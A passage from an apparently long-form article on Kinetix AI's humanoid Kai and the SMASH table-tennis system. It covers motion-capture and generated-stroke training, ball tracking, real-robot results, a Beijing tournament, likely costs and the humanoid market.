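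Handing someone a gift is a good test of touch, because the gift falls if the robot lets go too early and the visitor has to tug if it lets go too late. A 200-gram gift pulls down on the fingers with about 2 newtons. Once the visitor carries half the weight, the pull drops to 1 newton, and the controller can open the hand when it detects that change. A hand that opened on a two-second timer would look much the same to most visitors, but they could tell the difference by waiting five seconds before taking the gift.

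The fair lasted five days. If Kai had given out a gift every five minutes for six hours a day, it would have made 360 attempts, enough to measure its success rate to within about five percentage points. Neither report gives the number of gifts, drops or staff interventions, or mentions the household tasks from the launch, such as loading a dishwasher or folding clothes.

### How SMASH learned its strokes

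The evidence for the table tennis system is much better. Ren and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Kinetix AI developed the first version on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, and reported its failures as well as its successes.

They began with 400 recordings of people hitting a ball, made with motion capture, in which cameras around the room track markers on a person's body. Each clip lasts 1.08 seconds, with the racket meeting the ball at the midpoint, and together the clips last just over seven minutes. Software adapted the strokes to the G1's body and labelled each with the racket's position at contact, relative to the robot's torso.

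Seven minutes of recorded strokes don't include every kind of shot. If nobody hit a high ball far to the left, the robot has no example to follow there. The team therefore trained a generative model, a variational autoencoder, to add strokes. Its encoder compresses a recorded movement into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list and a starting posture back into a movement, so new numbers produce new strokes. During training, the team penalised feet that sank into the floor, a sudden jump at the start, and strokes whose phases came in the wrong order.

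Some generated strokes look natural but would make the robot fall, so the team tested every stroke on a simulated G1. They kept only those that the robot could perform stably and in which the racket met the ball near the middle of the clip. They then trained policies on different collections of strokes and compared them in simulation. A stroke counted as a success if the racket's position, angle and speed were all close enough to the planned values.

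| Recorded strokes | Generated strokes | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | none | 73.6% |
| 200 | none | 76.9% |
| 400 | none | 76.6% |
| 60 | 5,000 | 83.1% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 82.3% |
| 400 | 5,000 | 86.4% |
| 400 | 10,000 | 85.9% |

Doubling the recordings from 200 to 400 made no difference, while adding generated strokes raised the success rate by about ten points. Even 60 recordings with 5,000 generated strokes did better than 400 recordings alone. The generated strokes probably helped by filling gaps in the recordings' coverage of the space around the robot. Once that space was well covered, another 5,000 strokes gave no further improvement.

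### Matching a stroke to the ball

When a ball approaches, SMASH predicts where the racket should meet it and looks up the stroke i whose contact point lies closest:

i* = argminᵢ ‖p_hit − pᵢ‖

Here p_hit is the planned contact point and pᵢ is the contact point of stroke i, both relative to the robot's torso. If the ball will arrive 35 cm to the right, 20 cm in front and 10 cm above the reference point on the torso, a stroke that makes contact at 33, 22 and 9 cm is only 3 cm away, so it is a good model.

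In training, the team rewarded the policy both for imitating that stroke and for hitting the ball as planned, so the robot does not simply replay the stroke. They left the wrist out of the imitation so that the wrist could freely correct the racket. They scored the racket's position only within 0.02 seconds of contact, and its angle and speed only within 0.1 seconds.

The team also raised the standard for a good hit gradually. When it applied the strict standard from the start, the success rate fell to 22.6%, because the untrained policy almost never received a reward it could learn from.

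The human examples clearly raised the success rate, which was 75.3% without them. But copying the whole body did not raise it further than copying just the arm swing. The training method of HITTER, an earlier system that imitates only upper-body forehand and backhand swings, reached 86.6% in the same simulation. Whole-body examples did make the movements more human-like and allowed low crouching shots and smashes, which matters to Kinetix AI's case for a human-like robot.

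### Seeing the ball

A ball at 5 metres per second crosses the 2.74-metre table in about 0.55 seconds, so the robot has little time to react. In the version with onboard vision, a stereo camera on the G1's head takes 60 pictures a second, and the ball moves 8 cm between pictures. SMASH estimates the positions of both the ball and the robot more than 50 times a second.

A neural network first finds the ball in the left and right images. The software then uses colour to locate the ball's centre more exactly, and uses the shift between the two images to calculate how far away it is. A second camera, tilted downwards, reads seven printed markers on the table 120 times a second to work out where the robot is standing.

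Detecting the balls by colour alone would have been unreliable. With the neural network switched off and a large yellow object in view, the system detected none of 20 balls.

A series of positions gives the ball's speed, and a physical model predicts the rest of its flight. Between bounces, the acceleration is

a = −k‖v‖v − g

where v is the velocity, k the strength of air resistance and g the downward acceleration of gravity. At a bounce, the model reverses the vertical speed and reduces both the vertical and horizontal speeds. Leaving out the bounce raised the average error in the predicted contact point from 3.5 to 12.7 cm.

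The planner then calculates how fast the racket must move. Along the line at right angles to the racket's surface,

V = v_in − (v_in − v_out) ÷ (1 + e)

where v_in and v_out are the ball's speeds before and after the hit and e measures how well it bounces off the racket. Take the direction towards the opponent as positive and assume e = 0.8. A ball arriving at −5 metres per second and leaving at +5 needs a racket speed of −5 + 10 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.6 metres per second. Sending it back at 8 metres per second needs 2.2.

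### Results on the real robot

Ren and colleagues compared onboard vision with a motion-capture system in the room, using 20 balls for each.

| Sensing | Balls hit | Balls returned to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Onboard cameras | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

If the two kinds of sensing were equally good, motion capture would do better by this much about one time in 30 by chance. The racket's centre was off by 6 to 7 cm with both kinds of sensing, so most of the error came from controlling the body rather than from seeing the ball. A racket is about 15 cm wide, which explains why the robot hit almost everything. Its errors in angle and speed, which determine whether the ball lands on the table, were larger with the onboard cameras.

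In a longer test, a launcher fired 642 balls to random places over 50 minutes. The robot returned 59.7% of them, touched another 34.0% without returning them, and failed to detect 1.2%. It returned 66.7% of balls on the forehand but 38.9% on the backhand, where its arm blocked the camera more often and it had to stretch further. Of all the demonstrations, this test comes closest to repeated autonomous work, although 50 minutes is far shorter than a work shift.

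If each return is independent, a robot that returns 59.7% of balls makes five returns in a row 8% of the time, while one that returns 90%, the rate measured with motion capture, does so 59% of the time. Viewers therefore can't learn much about a robot's usual play from a few clips of long rallies unless they also know how the robot was tracking the ball.

The head camera has a limited field of view, so the robot can lose the ball when it crouches or swings hard. The team therefore used motion capture to demonstrate the low shots and smashes, and the smash needed a separate policy. Onboard vision let the robot play outdoors, which the team says no earlier humanoid had done.

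The model also leaves out spin. The surface of a 40 mm ball turning 50 times a second moves at 6.3 metres per second, faster than the ball was flying in the example above. When a spinning ball touches the racket, friction pushes it sideways or upwards, but SMASH calculates the hit as if there were no friction. A human opponent could exploit this by serving with spin.

### SMASH 2.0 and a game to 11 points

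In August, the Hong Kong and Kinetix AI team released a video of two humanoids playing a complete game of table tennis to 11 points. In 网易's *人形机器人开始打国球了！两台机器人完整打完11分制比赛* (2026), Ping Luo and Li Yinghui, who leads motion control at Kinetix AI, explain how they extended the system. SMASH 2.0 can serve and handle both short balls near the net and long ones. The team's goal for version 3.0 is spin.

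To reach a short ball, the robot must lean over the table without bumping into it. To teach such movements, the team recorded people playing, mainly coaches wearing motion-capture equipment, for four to eight hours a day over one to two months. That is between 120 and 480 hours, depending on how many days they worked. The first version's strokes totaled seven minutes, although the new hours presumably include pauses and unusable movements.

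The robots played the game autonomously, with no remote control and nobody feeding them balls. They had to serve for this to work, since an earlier system that could only return balls would have needed a person to start each point. Finishing a game doesn't require long rallies, though. A point also ends when a robot misses, so even poor players can reach 11 points. Reporting the number of shots per rally and the share of serves that landed, along with the score, would be more informative.

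It is also unclear which body played that game, or whether the robots used their own cameras. Both robots ran the same software. Operators could choose a faster or slower style in advance, but the robots could not yet learn an opponent's habits during a game. The team saves successful and failed rallies for later training.

After the G1, the system ran on at least two other robots, Kai and AgiBot's A3, according to an interview with Luo that 网易 published on 3 August. Visitors could play against a robot at the August fair. Kai has no published return rate, and the 59.7% measured on the smaller G1 may not apply to it.

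### The tournament in Beijing

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August, included table tennis for the first time. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team from Hong Kong reached the final on 25 August and lost 2–0 to a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Peking University's *PKU-BAAI Team Crowned Champions at World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) gives the same date for the win.

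Second place is the best independent result for SMASH, because opponents tried to win and the organisers set the rules. It is not a result for Kai's body. Every team used AgiBot's A3, which is also 173 cm tall but weighs only 55 kg, 15 kg less than Kai. (Zhang counts 12 teams, while 新京报's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), a newspaper report, counts 16.)

The tournament also did not test onboard vision. The robots relied on ten high-speed cameras, eight overhead and two near the net, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Zhang Shanghang (仉尚航), who leads the Peking University team, told 新京报 that shared motion capture was fairer because the teams' own vision systems varied so much in quality. SMASH therefore competed without its onboard vision, one of its main technical advances.

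The rules also suited the robots by discouraging short balls and giving each robot ten seconds to serve. An organiser told Zhang that matches involved no preset movements, but a member of another team said that serves relied more on planned trajectories, while returns had to respond to the game in real time. One team cut a groove into its robot's racket hand to hold the ball, and the robot served with that hand alone.

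Luo said that some opponents' robots barely moved their legs, while his could hop on both feet and returned the ball in more varied ways. He admitted that it performed very well in the exhibition but was unstable in matches. Despite its more human-like style, his robot did not win, but the teams differed in many other ways, so one final isn't enough to judge the effect of style.

#### The rally with an Olympic champion

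At the opening ceremony, an A3 exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. Reports differ on whose software controlled it. Global Times, citing AgiBot, credits SpikePingpong, which AgiBot developed with Peking University. But 香港文匯報's *港大機器人0:2惜敗北大奪銀* (2026) says the Hong Kong team shared the stage with Ding, and Luo described the rally to 新京报 as a surprise from his own team's system. The robot was therefore more likely running the Hong Kong team's software.

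Luo added that Ding was in effect feeding the robot balls to keep the rally going. At a return rate of 90%, the robot would make 20 returns in a row about 12% of the time, and a cooperative partner makes that more likely. Her shots still spread wider from side to side than the system had trained for, and the robot took large steps to reach them.

### What carries over to another body

SMASH consists of separate parts, so adapting it to a new robot doesn't require starting again. The ball's flight depends on gravity, air and the table regardless of who is playing, while the strokes depend on the robot's arm length, motor strength and the position of its centre of mass.

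| Part | On a new body |
|---|---|
| Recognising the ball | largely reusable |
| Predicting its flight | reusable |
| Planning the racket's position, direction and speed | reusable, with new limits on reach |
| Camera positions | need new calibration |
| Human recordings | reusable, but software must retarget them |
| Generated strokes | need a new check in simulation |
| Whole-body policy | needs adaptation or new training |

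This division follows from the design of the first version and is consistent with 网易's interview of 3 August. According to the interview, Kai, the G1 and the A3 all perform the same chain of tasks but need whole-body control adapted to each robot. The company calls this "one brain, many forms", which describes the planning better than the movement.

Luo told Zhang that human movements transfer more naturally to a robot as tall as an adult. That applies equally to the A3, which is as tall as Kai but lighter. An organiser estimated that a robot may have only 0.3 seconds to see the ball, decide and swing. If Kai can accelerate its body at about 2.7 m/s², the balance limit estimated earlier for braking, it can shift by only 12 cm in that time and has to cover the rest by leaning and stretching. Its extra waist and shoulder joints could give it a longer reach than the A3.

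The right measurements, as Luo has said, are how much of the model a new robot can reuse and how much data and engineering it needs. Only the Peking University team has said how long a move took: about ten days, from an arm on a rail to a humanoid. AgiBot gave the tournament teams, including those from Peking University and Hong Kong, its robot, a motion-control model and advice on adjusting it. Ten days is therefore not a fair estimate for a robot whose maker has no such model ready.

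### What Kai costs

At the launch, Kinetix AI expected Kai to cost less than 40,000 dollars and planned to mass-produce it later in 2026, according to Humanoid.guide. The same site's catalogue lists Kai at 80,000 dollars, but that entry is undated, unverified and describes a prototype, so it is weak evidence that the price has doubled. Neither figure is a confirmed selling price. The lower one may be a target for mass production, and the higher one an estimate for a robot built in small numbers.

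The lower price, 40,000 dollars, would be hard to reach with so many parts. It comes to about 480 dollars for each of the 83 joints that may have motors, and that has to cover the battery, computers, frame, skin, assembly and profit as well as the motors. The cost of the skin alone could determine whether the price is achievable. As an illustration, its 18,000 sensing points would cost 1,800 dollars at 10 cents each, but nearly half the robot's price at one dollar each.

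How long the robot lasts matters more to a buyer than its price. A robot that worked eight hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years would cost $5.60 an hour at the lower price and $11.10 at the higher one, before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it lasted only one year, those figures would triple.

Much cheaper robots exist, though they do less. DoNews's *人形机器人*, a page of industry headlines, lists a two-armed Unitree humanoid with 15 to 31 degrees of freedom, starting at 26,900 yuan (about $3,800). Only tasks that need Kai's hands, skin or human proportions would justify its higher price.

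### The parts went on sale first

By September, Kinetix AI was selling two other products worldwide, the KAI Hand and the KAI Halo Lite, a lightweight version of its recording headset. It had already delivered both to industrial customers, according to Gasgoo's *Former Huawei executive develops humanoid robot, secures 500 million yuan financing* (2026). The article describes Kai as a platform for training and real-world tasks but doesn't list it among the products on sale. It also doesn't give the customers' names, the prices or the number of units, so the deliveries could be anything from a few trial units to regular sales.

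Selling these parts first makes sense for a company that wants other robot makers to use its model. A customer can fit the hand to an existing robot arm and use the headset to record its own workers without trusting an entire humanoid or waiting for Kai's balance and body skin to be ready.

网易 concludes from Luo's account that the company's main aim is a model platform for robots from many makers, rather than sales of Kai, its reference body. 雷峰网 lists company claims for the supporting software, including that it makes data production ten times as efficient and training five times as fast on average. The article doesn't give the baseline for either comparison, so a prospective customer can learn almost nothing from the numbers.

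It is still unclear how such a platform would make money. Gao Jiyang, who heads the robot company 星海图, expects the industry mainly to sell tokens, meaning customers would pay for each unit of the model's output. But he also told 中国电子报 that more than 100 open-source foundation models had appeared in 18 months, with a marked advance about every three months. A robot maker could start from one of those for free, so Kinetix AI would need to show that its own model performs better or takes less work to adapt. The missing figures on reuse therefore matter commercially as well as scientifically.

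### A market growing around it

Companies shipped about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and Chinese firms shipped around 74% of them, or about 13,000. An official at China's industry ministry expects output to pass 100,000 this year, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *AI机器人上新！你的人形机甲、半人马“同事”即将上岗* (2026). Unlike shipments, output can include robots that nobody has bought yet.

紫牛新闻's *机器人能跟人一起打乒乓了* (2026) reports that AgiBot alone had shipped more than 10,000 humanoids by June. That gives it a lead in manufacturing experience and in knowledge of what breaks. At the Shanghai conference in July, it presented the A3 Ultra, a 174 cm version of its humanoid, for hotel reception, exhibition tours and shops. Kai is almost the same height and was announced for some of the same jobs, so the two robots will be rivals.
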